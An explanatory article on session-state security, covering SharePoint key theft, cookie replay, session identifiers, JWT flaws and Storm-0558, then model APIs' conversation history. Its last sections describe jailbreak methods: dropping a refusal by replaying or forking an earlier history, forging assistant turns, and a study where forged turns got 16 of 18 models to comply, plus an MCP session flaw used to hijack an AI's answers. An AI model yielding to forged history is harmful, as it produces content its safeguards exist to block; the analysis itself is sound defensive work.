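In July 2025 attackers stole machine keys directly from SharePoint servers, which run on ASP.NET. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July or earlier. The attackers combined two flaws to get past the login and run code, then uploaded a small script that read the machine key and sent it to them. Microsoft identified two groups working for the Chinese state and a third group, also based in China, that used the access to install ransomware. The flaws affected servers that organizations ran themselves, but not Microsoft's cloud version of SharePoint.

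Attackers who control a server have good reason to steal its key. An update closes the flaw they came in through, but the patched server still accepts any ViewState with a valid tag and rebuilds the objects inside, so attackers with the key can get back in. The Dutch security company Eye Security, which noticed large-scale attacks on 18 July and soon found dozens of compromised servers, warned that "patching alone is not enough" (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day*, 2025).

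Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) acknowledged that the regular July update had only partly fixed the flaws. It asked customers to install a new update, change their machine keys and restart the web server. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), recommended changing the keys both before and after installing the update. The first change locks out anyone who already has the key. An attacker could still steal the new key before the update is installed, which is presumably why CISA recommended the second change.

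Changing the keys removes only one of the attackers' ways back into the server. CISA warned that malicious modules would load again when the server restarted unless administrators had removed them from its configuration. Still, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* describes the key change as the most critical step in removing the attackers' main means of keeping access.

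The thefts resumed a year later, in July 2026, when attackers began to exploit another SharePoint flaw. Antipov (2026), in *В SharePoint снова 0day*, reported that they could steal a server's keys with a single request. Once again, the patch alone was not enough. WinFuture's *SharePoint unter Beschuss* (2026) counted four exploited SharePoint flaws within a month. In August, Jones (2026), in *Researchers warn about chained SharePoint sequence*, reported that attackers were using yet another flaw, which bypassed the login. Any service that relies on a key to recognize its own data has to plan for the theft of that key. This includes model providers that return encrypted reasoning to their clients.

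### Old cookies that still pass

A server can keep its key secret, compute the MAC correctly and check it every time, and still accept the wrong data. Ruby on Rails, another popular web framework, stores session data in a cookie by default, according to the Ruby on Rails security guide. When its developers were discussing this design in March 2007, James (2007), in *Replay attacks with cookie session*, pointed out what would happen if a shop kept a customer's credit there. With a credit of $20 and a purchase of $15, the example works like this:

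| What the customer does | Credit in the cookie | MAC valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the credit and saves a copy of the cookie | $20 | Yes |
| Buys an item for $15 and receives a new cookie | $5 | Yes |
| Replaces the new cookie with the saved copy | $20 | Yes |

The customer can now spend the $20 again, as often as they like. The MAC is still valid because the shop did issue this customer a cookie for $20, but it contains no information about whether the shop has issued a newer cookie since.

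Adding the customer's name to the tagged data wouldn't help, because the cookie does belong to that customer. An expiry time would limit how long the customer could reuse the cookie, but they could still spend the credit many times before it expired. The usual solution is a nonce, a code that the server includes in the cookie and accepts only once, so the server has to remember which codes it has already seen. James thought this would be very hard in Rails, since a site may run on several servers and a cookie used on one would have to become invalid on all others.

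Another contributor to *Replay attacks with cookie session* agreed that Rails would need HMAC for integrity and some kind of nonce wherever a replayed session could do harm. The contributor argued that Rails should either make cookie sessions safe against replay or choose a different default, because new developers couldn't be expected to do the security analysis themselves. Rails kept cookies as the default. In *A note on cookie based sessions*, Seifried (2013) later called replay an inherent limitation of sessions without a record on the server. He wrote that people accepted it because a site doesn't need a database for such sessions, which is especially convenient when it has many servers.

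The same limitation affects logging out, as Fu and colleagues pointed out in 2001. Threatpost's *Security Issue in Ruby on Rails Could Expose Cookies* reports researcher G.S. McNamara's finding that cookies from Rails versions 2.0 to 4.0 remained valid after the user logged out.

The harm from replaying an old cookie depends on what the cookie contains. An old language preference does no harm, but an old credit balance costs the shop money. Replaying an old conversation can also be harmless or harmful. Even if a provider tagged the whole history, a client could send back an earlier version, without the last few messages, and continue from there. People do this legitimately when they reword a question and ask for a new answer. But a client can also use it to remove a refusal from the model's input without forging anything, and the provider couldn't detect this from the tag.

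A nonce would let the shop reject the old cookie, but the shop would then need a record that all its servers could read and update. If it has to keep such a record anyway, it can store the credit there and use the cookie only to identify the customer.

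## Server-side sessions

Once the shop keeps the credit in its own database, the browser holds only a session identifier, which contains nothing worth editing. The customer also no longer gains anything by saving an old cookie, because the old cookie and the new one lead to the same record.

The danger now is that someone else may get the identifier. *Session Management*, guidance from the web security non-profit OWASP, describes an identifier as temporarily equivalent to the strongest login method the site uses. The server treats whoever presents it as the customer.

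### From first visit to logout

A visit to a shop might go like this, with single letters in place of real identifiers:

| Time | What happens | Identifier in the browser | Record on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana opens the shop's page | A | Basket empty, no user |
| 10:05 | She adds a lamp | A | Basket: lamp, no user |
| 10:10 | She logs in | B | Basket: lamp, user: Ana |
| 11:10 | The server renews the identifier | C | Basket: lamp, user: Ana |
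| 11:30 | She logs out | None, unless she saved a copy | Deleted |

The server generates a random identifier, creates a record under it and sends the identifier to the browser in a cookie. It looks up the record on every later request. When the user logs in, the server issues a new identifier and cancels the old one. When the user logs out, the server deletes the record, so a saved copy of the cookie no longer matches anything, whereas a saved Rails cookie still worked after logout.

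Many people never log out, so sessions also need time limits. *Session management*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, describes three. An idle timeout ends the session after a period without requests. An absolute timeout ends it after a fixed period, even if the user is active. A renewal timeout replaces the session identifier without asking the user to log in again, so a stolen identifier is useful for less time. The server must enforce all three because a client can ignore an expiry date, as Fu and colleagues showed with the WSJ.com cookie.

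The server can also end a session early, for instance when the user changes their password or when somebody signs in from an unfamiliar device. It only has to delete one record, and nobody else has to log in again.

### How long an identifier has to be

An attacker who sends random identifiers succeeds as soon as one of them matches any open session. If an identifier has *B* random bits, it has 2^B possible values. With *S* sessions open, each guess has a chance of S / 2^B of matching one. At *A* guesses per second, the expected time until the first match is

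`2^B / (S × A)` seconds.

Karnes, in *Insufficient Session ID Length*, an article for OWASP, considers a fairly active site with 10,000 open sessions and a very large one with 100,000. For the larger site, Karnes also assumes an attacker who can guess ten times as fast. The formula gives these times:

| Random bits | 10,000 sessions, 1,000 guesses per second | 100,000 sessions, 10,000 guesses per second |
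|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 64 | 58,000 years | 585 years |
| 128 | 10²⁴ years | 10²² years |

OWASP sets the minimum for session identifiers at 64 bits of entropy. It advises developers to use the identifiers their framework generates, and to use at least 128 bits if they must create their own.

An older formula from MITRE gives half that time, 292 years instead of 585. Halving is correct when only one session is open, because an attacker who tries every value in turn will on average find that session's ID halfway through. When many sessions are open, the attacker will usually find one long before the halfway point, and dividing by *S* already accounts for that.

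The formula uses the number of random bits, which security writers call entropy, and a long identifier may contain few of them. A hexadecimal character can hold four bits, so 16 characters can hold 64. If the first eight characters are always the same, only 32 random bits remain, and the 585 years for the larger site becomes 4 seconds.

### Identifiers that others could predict

Netcraft's *Security Advisory 2001-01.1* (2001) describes 112-bit session identifiers that were almost entirely predictable. Several Java application servers built them from the time, a running count of sessions, the server's network address and a 16-bit random number. Some servers left the random number at zero, and many others chose it once at startup and reused it for everyone. A simple encoding turned the result into letters and digits that looked random.

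Netcraft confirmed that a visitor could work out other people's identifiers from their own, even on sites that used SSL. Competitors could also tell how busy a site was from the running count in its identifiers. ATG, IBM and Sun issued patches. The standard fix is to generate identifiers with a cryptographically secure random number generator, as the Java server Tomcat had already done since version 3.2.

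The mistake has reappeared in AI software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects AI applications to external tools and data sources. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes an MCP server component, oatpp-mcp, that used the memory address of each session's record as the session identifier. Programs reuse memory addresses, so one client's identifier could later be assigned to another client.

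A stolen session identifier usually lets the thief read the victim's data. In oatpp-mcp, it let the thief send requests in the victim's name, and the server delivered the answers to the victim's AI application. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude for an image-processing package and received the name of a package the attacker had chosen. The MCP specification at the time already required secure identifiers, and MCP's designers have since removed sessions from the protocol.

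### Session fixation

Random identifiers don't protect a session if the attacker supplies the identifier. *Session Fixation Vulnerability in Web-based Applications* (Kolšek, 2002) describes how an attacker can plant an identifier in the victim's browser before the victim logs in, for example through a link that contains it. If the site keeps the same identifier after login, the attacker can use it to enter the victim's account.

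Some servers accepted any identifier that a browser proposed and created a session for it. Stricter servers accepted only identifiers they had issued, but an attacker could often get one by visiting the site. Encrypting the connection did not prevent the attack, because the attacker did not need to read the victim's traffic. Kolšek's company had found the flaw in almost every web system it had come across, including many online banks. In 2007 Kolšek added a note crediting Jeff Jancula, of the bank First Union, with describing the idea publicly in August 2001.

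The fix is for the application to ignore any identifier the browser presents at login and always issue a new one, as it did at 10:10 in Ana's visit. Kolšek saw no compelling reason for any application to do otherwise.

According to *Language-Based Web Session Integrity* (2020), HotCRP, a program that scientific conferences use to handle submitted papers, changed the session identifier at login only if the session's record was still empty. A session that already contained data kept its old identifier, so an attacker who could set cookies in a victim's browser could still carry out the attack. HotCRP's developer has fixed the flaw.

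### Stolen identifiers

An eavesdropper can copy an identifier from unencrypted traffic. A site can prevent this by encrypting every page and giving the cookie the `Secure` attribute, which tells the browser never to send it over an unencrypted connection. SprintPCS had omitted the attribute in 2001. OWASP warns that a site needs it even after shutting down its unencrypted version, because an attacker who controls the network can trick the browser into sending an unencrypted request that includes the cookie.

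*Shepherd* (2018) presents a tool that logs in to websites automatically and looks for login cookies without this attribute. In initial manual checks, a copied cookie was enough to take over a session on every site tested. These checks were needed because a site might have other defences.

A malicious script that gets into one of the site's pages can also read cookies unless they have the `HttpOnly` attribute. Even then, the script can send requests from the victim's browser while the page is open, and the browser will attach the cookies to each one.

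Neither attribute stops malware on the user's computer. In December 2022, malware on an engineer's laptop at CircleCI, a company that builds and tests other companies' software, stole a session cookie. The engineer had logged in with two-factor authentication, but the thief could skip that step because a server issues the cookie after it. CircleCI (2023) reported that the attacker used the cookie to reach its production systems and copied customers' keys and access tokens on 22 December. A customer first alerted CircleCI to suspicious activity a week later.

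Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) say in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that no software can reliably prevent malware from stealing cookies, because malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps them. They describe a defense for Chrome that stops a thief from renewing a stolen cookie on another computer. For each session, a security chip in the user's computer generates a key that nobody can export. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to prove that it has the key to get the next one. A thief can use a stolen cookie only until it expires, though malware that stays on the user's computer can still act from there.

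Ackerman and colleagues report that Google saw a significant reduction in theft from sessions that used an early version, but they give no figure. According to Feisty Duck's *Google Debuts Device Bound Session Credentials Against Session Hijacking*, people at Google had been trying to bind sessions this way for more than a decade. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reports that the company turned the protection on by default in May 2026 for Workspace customers who use Chrome on Windows.

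### Requests sent from another site

A browser may attach a site's cookies to any request that goes to that site, even if a page on a different site triggered the request. A malicious page can therefore make a visitor's browser send the visitor's bank an instruction with a genuine cookie attached, although the attacker never learns the session identifier in the cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. Websites that recognize visitors by cookie are exposed to it. Programs that call a model API usually avoid it because they add a secret key to each request themselves.

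The `SameSite` attribute tells the browser to leave the cookie out of requests that come from other sites. MDN considers this only part of a complete defence. A site can also put a random value in each of its forms and reject any form that comes back without it, since a page on another site can't read the value.

Login forms need the same protection, although the visitor isn't logged in yet. In HotCRP, a malicious page could log a visitor in to the attacker's account, which would then receive anything the visitor submitted, such as an unpublished paper. *Language-Based Web Session Integrity* proposes a fix, but notes that an attacker who can set cookies from the network or from a neighbouring site on the same domain can still achieve the same result. To prevent that, a site can add a special prefix to its cookie's name, which makes the browser reject the cookie unless the site itself set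 it over an encrypted connection.

### Records that belong to someone else

A session identifies the caller, but many requests also name another record, such as an invoice. Suppose Ana logs in and asks for invoice 1042, which belongs to Ben. If the server checks only that Ana is logged in and that the invoice exists, she will get Ben's invoice without stealing or forging anything.

The fix is to store the owner's name in each record and compare it with the session's user on every request. A model provider that stores conversations and lets clients continue them by identifier needs the same check. A server can also check who owns the session itself. In its reply to Netcraft, IBM said that version 3 of its WebSphere server tied each session to the user's login and refused everyone else, so a guessed identifier wasn't enough to use someone's session.

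If a server doesn't check who owns a record, the record's number has to be as hard to guess as a password. In *Brute-Force Exploitation of Web Application Session IDs*, Endler (2001) examined 123greetings.com, which showed a greeting card to anyone who supplied its number. The number consisted mostly of the date and time, followed by five digits that rose steadily. A card sent within a given ten minutes had about 1.1 million possible numbers. A single computer could try them all in about three days, and cards stayed online for 30 days. Endler told the site about the problem in August 2001, but it had not changed its numbering scheme by November.

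Random numbers would have made the cards' web addresses hard to guess. But web addresses also appear in browser histories and server logs, and anyone who found one there could still have opened the card.

### What it costs to keep the state

A site that runs on many machines has to make each session's record available to whichever machine receives the next request. It can put all the records in a shared store, but then every request has to wait for a lookup. Many requests also require a write, because the server has to record when the user was last active to enforce an idle timeout. If the store fails, every machine loses access to the sessions.

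The site can instead keep each record in one machine's memory and send the visitor back to that machine every time. This avoids the shared store, but the site can't move visitors from a busy machine to an idle one. If a machine restarts, its sessions may disappear, and its visitors then have to log in again.

Login records take up much less space than conversations. At 2 kilobytes each, 100,000 login records take up 200 megabytes. The same number of conversations, at 400 kilobytes each, would take up 40 gigabytes.

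The operator also becomes responsible for the stored data. According to OWASP, a session record may include the user's name, e-mail address, network address and access rights, and sometimes a credit card number. The operator has to decide how long to keep the data, make sure it is actually deleted, and produce it if a court asks. An operator whose server sends the state to the client and keeps no copy avoids much of this work.

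A shared store is also a valuable target, because someone who copies it gets every customer's records, whereas a stolen cookie gives access to only one account. If the store contains the session identifiers themselves, the thief can also take over every open session. A site can prevent these takeovers by storing only a hash of each identifier and hashing the incoming one before each lookup.

OWASP also advises encrypting sensitive data in the store, but encryption doesn't protect the data if an attacker also steals the keys. In the CircleCI theft, which involved customers' secrets rather than session records, CircleCI had encrypted all the stolen data, but the attacker extracted the keys from a running program. Client-held state also has a single point of failure, the server's key, as the SharePoint thefts showed. However, a stolen signing key doesn't by itself reveal what every user has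 stored.

These drawbacks grow when an application consists of many services, perhaps run by different teams or companies, because each service would have to consult the same store. With a signed token, a service can check the user's identity and permissions without contacting the server that issued it, which is why MDN describes tokens as popular for distributed applications. MDN still recommends server-side sessions wherever an application's design allows them, because tokens are more complicated and introduce vulnerabilities of their own.

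## Signed tokens

The usual format for a signed token is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015) defined as an internet standard in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*. A JWT works much like the cookie that Fu and colleagues proposed in 2001, but that cookie went back only to the site that made it, whereas a company can issue a JWT for services that other teams or companies run. The format therefore offers a choice of algorithms and lets each application decide what a token must contain, and attackers have exploited both kinds of flexibility.

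### What a token contains

A signed JWT has three parts, separated by periods. Decoded, the standard's own example looks like this:

| Part | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Header | `{"typ":"JWT", "alg":"HS256"}` | This is a JWT, and its signature is an HMAC that uses SHA-256 |
| Claims | `{"iss":"joe", "exp":1300819380, "http://example.com/is_root":true}` | The issuer is "joe", the token expires on 22 March 2011 at 18:43 UTC, and the holder is "root", a common name for an administrator |
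| Signature | `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk` | The HMAC tag |

A claim is a statement with a name and a value. The standard reserves a few short names, such as `iss` and `exp`, and applications can add their own. The third claim in the example uses a web address as its name so that it won't clash with another company's claim.

The server encodes the header and the claims in characters that are safe in a web address, then computes

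`signature = HMAC(key, encoded header ‖ "." ‖ encoded claims)`

The token is encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains it can read it. Servers can also encrypt JWTs, and the format allows only authenticated encryption, which prevents the mistake that exposed ASP.NET's machine keys.

### One key or two

HS256, the algorithm in the example, uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. Suppose a company has a login server and ten services that accept its tokens. All eleven need the key, so an intruder on any one of them could create a token for any user, and the other services would accept it.

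A public-key signature avoids this. The login server signs with a private key that never leaves it and publishes a matching public key, which the services can use to check signatures but not to create them. An intruder on one of the ten services finds only the public key. Jones and colleagues recommend that JWT software support two algorithms of this kind, RS256 and ES256. They suit tokens that pass between companies, because the issuer doesn't have to trust every receiver with the power to issue tokens.

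A receiver can show a public-key signature to an outsider as proof of who signed, but an HMAC tag can't serve as this proof because the receiver could have computed it.

### What the receiver has to check

Taken together, the standard and the security guidance that followed it require roughly these checks:

1. Confirm that the text has the form of a JWT.
2. Decode the header, and reject the token if the header contains a parameter that the receiver doesn't understand and has no instruction to ignore.
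3. Confirm that the algorithm in the header is one that the receiver has already decided to accept.
4. Find the key, and confirm that it is meant for that algorithm.
5. Verify the signature over the header and claims exactly as they arrived.
6. Decode the claims.
7. Confirm that the receiver trusts the issuer (`iss`) and that the key belongs to that issuer.
8. Confirm that the audience (`aud`), meaning the intended recipients, includes the receiver.
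9. Confirm that the expiry time (`exp`) hasn't passed. A token can also have a start time (`nbf`).

The receiver must reject the token if any check fails. Jones and colleagues allow some leeway when checking the token's times, usually no more than a few minutes, because clocks on separate machines differ.

Readers of the standard can easily miss some of these checks. Its validation procedure has ten numbered steps, and a token can pass all ten without the receiver checking its issuer, intended recipient or expiry time. The rules for those claims are in a separate section, which makes them all optional. The choice of algorithm comes up only in a note after the tenth step, under which an application "should" reject a token whose algorithm it finds unacceptable.

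### Algorithms taken from the token

One of the permitted algorithms, called "none", leaves the signature empty. It is meant for tokens that something else already protects, such as a signature on a larger document that contains the token. Every JWT implementation had to support it. Some libraries accepted any token with "none" in its header as valid, so anyone could forge a token for any user on a site that used such a library.

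A subtler flaw involved the two kinds of key. Many libraries had a single verification function that took a token and a key, and read the algorithm from the token's header. A server that expected RS256 would give the function its public key. But if the header said HS256, the function used that public key as the secret for an HMAC. Since the key was public, anyone could compute a signature that passed. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) credits Tim McLean with publishing this attack, called algorithm confusion. He published it in March 2015, two months before the standard came out.

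In both cases the server let the token determine how it would be checked. The shops that looked for their own address in the Referer header made the same mistake. The receiver can prevent this by choosing the algorithm in advance and using each key with only one algorithm, so that the header can confirm the algorithm but can't change it.

Some developers blocked the algorithm name "none". Their software required an exact match when it checked for forbidden algorithms but ignored capitalization when it chose one, so variants such as "nOnE" got through. A list of permitted algorithms doesn't have this weakness, because it excludes every value the developer didn't think of.

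The header can also contain a key. In 2018 the library node-jose accepted such keys by default, so an attacker could sign a token with their own key and enclose the matching public key. The signature was mathematically correct, and the standard allows a token to carry a key. *Chai* (Villa, Kim et al., 2026) attributes the flaw to a mismatch between the library, which left applications to decide which keys to trust, and the applications, which took a successful check to mean that the key was trustworthy. The library's developers then changed the default, so that applications have to opt in to accepting keys carried in tokens.

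Researchers have kept finding flaws in JWT libraries. *On The (In-)Security Of JavaScript Object* (2017) reports six flaws in widely used libraries. Tervoort (2023), in *Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens*, lists six affected libraries, most of which have many features. Three of them accepted an encrypted token where the application expected a signed one. This is unsafe because a sender normally encrypts a token with the receiver's public key, which anyone may have, so successful decryption doesn't show who wrote it. Two others could be made to compute billions of hashes before rejecting a bad token, so an attacker could overload a server without having seen a valid token.

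### A valid token in the wrong place

A token can pass every cryptographic check at a service it was not issued for. Suppose Ana's employer issues her a token for a calendar service. Once she presents it, the calendar service has a genuine, unexpired token in her name. A dishonest operator of that service, or an intruder who has broken into it, can then present the token to the payroll service, where the employer's signature will still be valid. Only the audience claim shows that the employer meant the token for the calendar service, and it helps only if the payroll service checks it.

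Sheffer and colleagues call this a substitution attack. When one issuer serves more than one application, or may do so later, they require each token to carry an audience claim and the receiver to reject a token without one. Several specifications for OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to another, had audience rules that contained a vulnerability. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, has approved changes to those specifications as a result.

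A single application can also mistake one kind of token for another. OpenID Connect, a login system based on OAuth, issues one kind of JWT to say who a user is and another to say that a user has logged out. To keep receivers from mistaking a logout token for a login token, the designers prohibited logout tokens from containing a particular claim. For new designs, Sheffer and colleagues recommend a more direct method: state the kind of token in the header and have every receiver check it. The original standard suggested the value "JWT" for that field, but this doesn't distinguish the tokens because every kind could have it.

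All of these are failures of binding. According to Jones and colleagues, nobody should base a decision on a token unless its contents are authenticated and "bound to the context necessary for the trust decision". The signature identifies who made a statement, and the claims specify whom it is about, where it is valid and when it expires. Neither establishes whether the issuer had the right to make the statement, so the receiver has to decide that from its own rules. In the standard's example, a correct signature shows that "joe" called somebody an administrator, but the receiver still needs to know whether joe can appoint administrators.

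A model provider that signed its model's replies would need to include the account, the conversation and the message's position in the signed data, and to compare all three with each request.

### Storm-0558

In 2023 foreign spies gained access to US government e-mail because of a failure to check which issuer a key belonged to. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents. The board found that Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to the Chinese state, had forged login tokens for Microsoft's hosted e-mail service.

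The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* gives Microsoft's earlier estimate of about 25 organizations, but the board's figure is more precise. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

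Storm-0558 had obtained one of the private keys with which Microsoft signed tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft used separate keys for businesses and governments, so the stolen key should not have worked on their accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In September 2018, the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise public keys at one shared address for applications that served both kinds of customer. It updated its documentation to say which keys were valid for which accounts, but it didn't add a check for this to the library it supplied for verifying signatures.

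The e-mail system switched to the shared address in 2022. Its developers assumed the library did all the necessary validation, so they didn't add an issuer check. The system then accepted a token for a government mailbox if its signature matched any of the published keys, including a consumer key. Villa and colleagues describe the same mismatch in node-jose, but in this case Microsoft had written both the library and the application. Microsoft fixed this by making the library automatically check which accounts a key is valid for.

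The key was also old. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer keys manually, and it stopped in 2021 after doing so contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no system to warn anyone about the age of the keys still in use.

Nobody has established how the group stole the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said it most probably came from a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. Microsoft corrected this in March 2024, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key, four months after admitting the error to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The company had investigated 46 hypotheses. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left its secure environment through operational errors and that the attackers reached it through an engineer's account.

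Forged tokens with a correct signature are hard to notice, since the signature is what a server checks. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security team noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the next day it saw alerts from a rule it had written for a log of mailbox access, which was available only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to recognize that the attackers were making their own tokens.

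### Ending a token early

When Ana logged out of the shop, the server deleted her session record and her cookie stopped working. A service that accepts JWTs has no session record to delete, so a token issued to her would remain valid until it expired, even if she had logged out, changed her password or left the company.

Many systems limit the problem by giving a user two tokens, an access token and a refresh token. Services check the access token without a lookup, and it expires after perhaps ten minutes. Her software then sends the refresh token to the login server, which looks it up and decides whether to issue another access token. If her employer closes her account at 10:03 and her access token expires at 10:10, she keeps her access for seven minutes. In return, if her software makes one request per second, it needs only one lookup for the 600 requests it makes in ten minutes.

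Seven minutes is too long for some purposes, so a service can keep a list of revoked tokens and check it on each request. The standard provides the `jti` claim, which gives each token a unique identifier to list. The service can remove an entry once its token has expired, so short lifetimes also keep the list short. If a system revokes 10,000 tokens a day, evenly spread, the list holds about 70 entries at a time when each token has ten minutes left to run, and 300,000 when each has 30 days left. Listing the full text of each token is less safe, because some software accepts more than one encoding of the same token, and a different encoding wouldn't match the list.

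Either way, the services again depend on a shared record, although it is much smaller than a session store. A receiver can also use `jti` as a nonce to prevent replay, but this too requires a record.

A revocation list does not help against a stolen signing key, because the thief can make new tokens with new identifiers. The issuer has to withdraw the key, which invalidates every token signed with it. After Storm-0558, Microsoft also had to clear cached data in other systems that would otherwise have kept accepting credentials derived from the stolen key. Routine key changes are easier than they were with ASP.NET's single machine key. A JWT's header can identify the key that signed it, so a server can accept both the old key and the new one until the old tokens expire.

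### The rules and what led to them

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020), which developers usually call RFC 8725, sets out the IETF's rules for avoiding these failures. Sheffer and colleagues' draft replacement, last revised on 21 August 2026, keeps those rules and adds several for attacks that came to light after 2020.

| What went wrong | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries took the algorithm from the token | The receiver decides which algorithms to accept, and each key works with only one | RFC 8725 |
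| Developers used passwords as HMAC keys, and anyone with a token could test guesses offline | A key must not be a password that a person could remember | RFC 8725 |
| Receivers accepted keys that didn't belong to the stated issuer | The receiver must confirm that the key is the issuer's | RFC 8725 |
| Tokens for one service worked at another | Tokens must name their audience if the issuer serves several applications, and receivers must check it | RFC 8725 |
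| Receivers confused tokens with different purposes | State the type of token, and write rules under which no token passes as two types | RFC 8725, expanded in the draft |
| Software blocked "none" but not its other spellings | List what is allowed, not what is forbidden | Draft |
| Libraries treated decryption as proof of authorship | Libraries must let the receiver tell signed tokens from encrypted ones | Draft |
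| One piece of code verified a token in one format, and another read the claims as if it were in a different format | Reject any token with characters that a JWT can't contain | Draft |
| Tokens could demand billions of hashes or expand to an enormous size | Limit both | Draft |

The draft also tightens the rules for "none" tokens, which libraries must not create or accept unless the application explicitly asks for them. A separate IETF draft would deprecate the "none" algorithm.

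The rule about issuers and keys had been public for more than three years when Storm-0558 broke into the State Department's email. Publishing a rule doesn't add the check to existing software, and developers who believe a library performs the check have no reason to look for the rule. Villa and colleagues therefore use their AI system to send the same token to more than 20 JWT libraries and record where the results differ. If the standard permits both behaviors, the system looks for applications that depend on the more permissive library and examines whether they perform the missing check themselves. The system found more than 100 suspected vulnerabilities in applications across JWTs and two other formats.

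In *Token Time Bomb*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also test JWT implementations systematically, and they list signature bypass and token spoofing among the flaws these implementations have introduced. Some of this research directly influenced the new rules, and Sheffer and colleagues thank Tervoort and two members of Yang's team for contributing to the draft.

The rule on algorithms works where developers apply it. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes a test on digital credentials that use a form of JWT. The verifier accepted only one algorithm, and it rejected both a token marked "none" and one designed for algorithm confusion before computing any signature. But the researchers had written the list of accepted algorithms into their own verifier. In most libraries the application has to supply that list, so two sites using the same library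 may not be equally safe.

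## Model endpoints: history sent by the client or stored by the provider

Model providers now offer developers much the same choice that websites had between cookies and server-side sessions. A program can send the whole conversation with every request, or the provider can store it so that the program sends only what is new. OpenAI supports both designs. Anthropic built its API around history sent by the client and added provider storage, as a beta feature, on 2 November 2026.

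### Two ways to continue a conversation

Developers who use OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, have to manage the conversation history themselves, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*. With the newer interface, Responses, they can either do that or have OpenAI store the history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* illustrates the first option with a knock-knock joke. The program sends "knock knock." as the user, "Who's there?" as the assistant and "Orange." as the user, and the model replies to the last line. The developer wrote the assistant's line, as in Anthropic's "Hello!" example.

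A program can leave the history with OpenAI by using one of two identifiers. The first, `previous_response_id`, identifies the model's latest response, which OpenAI has linked to earlier ones in a chain. The second identifies a conversation, a stored list of messages, tool calls and tool results that the program can reopen later or from another device. OpenAI also has a WebSocket mode, in which the program keeps one connection open and the server holds recent responses in memory.

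| Design | What the client sends on each turn | How long the provider keeps the history |
|---|---|---|
| Full history (OpenAI or Anthropic) | Every message | It needs no copy to continue the conversation |
| OpenAI response chain | New messages and the last response's identifier | 30 days by default |
| OpenAI conversation | New messages and the conversation's identifier | No 30-day limit |
| OpenAI WebSocket mode | New messages and the last response's identifier | Recent responses stay in the connection's memory |
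| Anthropic message thread (beta) | New messages | The thread expires 5 minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use |

Both companies present storage as a convenience. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) recommend threads because they make requests smaller and the first token arrive faster, and OpenAI recommends Responses because developers no longer have to resend the history themselves. The model reads the earlier messages in either design, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier input in a chain even though the client didn't send it again.

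### What the endpoints check

A client that sends the full history can write the assistant's messages as well as the user's. Anthropic has allowed this since at least the time of Claude 3, when its guide *Request and response examples for the Messages API* permitted "synthetic" assistant messages. On its newest models, Anthropic checks for changes to anything before an encrypted reasoning block. But according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, clients may omit the blocks from earlier turns when no tools are involved, and a history without any blocks doesn't get this check.

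Clients can write messages into the conversations OpenAI stores, so storage doesn't protect the history as it protected the shop's record, where customers couldn't write prices. According to OpenAI's *Conversations*, a program can create a conversation with messages already in it and add more later, up to 20 at a time. The roles listed for stored messages include "assistant", and the reference describes no check that a model wrote them. A program can therefore apparently store a conversation that never took place and continue it by identifier. A contributor to *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that developers can also delete older messages from a conversation, but not from a response chain.

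A response chain is harder to edit, but the client chooses where to continue it. The client can leave a later refusal out of the model's input by giving the identifier of an earlier response, just as it could by sending back an older copy of a tagged history. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* presents forking a conversation as a feature. The client also sends new messages in the same field that held the knock-knock joke. That field accepts assistant messages, so a client can probably add a forged reply at the end of a genuine chain.

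Whether storing a history with the provider protects it depends on what the client is allowed to write to the store. To ensure conversation integrity, a provider would have to refuse assistant messages from the client, or at least record which ones its model produced.

### Forged turns in 18 models

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025), Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem tested how 18 models respond to a forged history containing earlier turns that never took place. They chose 11 sensitive topics, ranging from a rant full of swearing to drugs and weapons, and made five attempts per topic with each model. They checked the output by hand and counted a topic as a success if the model complied at least once.

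Sixteen of the 18 models complied on at least some topics, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 complied on none. Both sizes of its successor, Llama 3.1, complied on all 11 topics, while OpenAI's o1 complied on six. Most successes came on the first attempt, so the generous counting rule probably made little difference. Russinovich and Salem also observed that a model that had complied on one topic could become more willing to discuss related ones.

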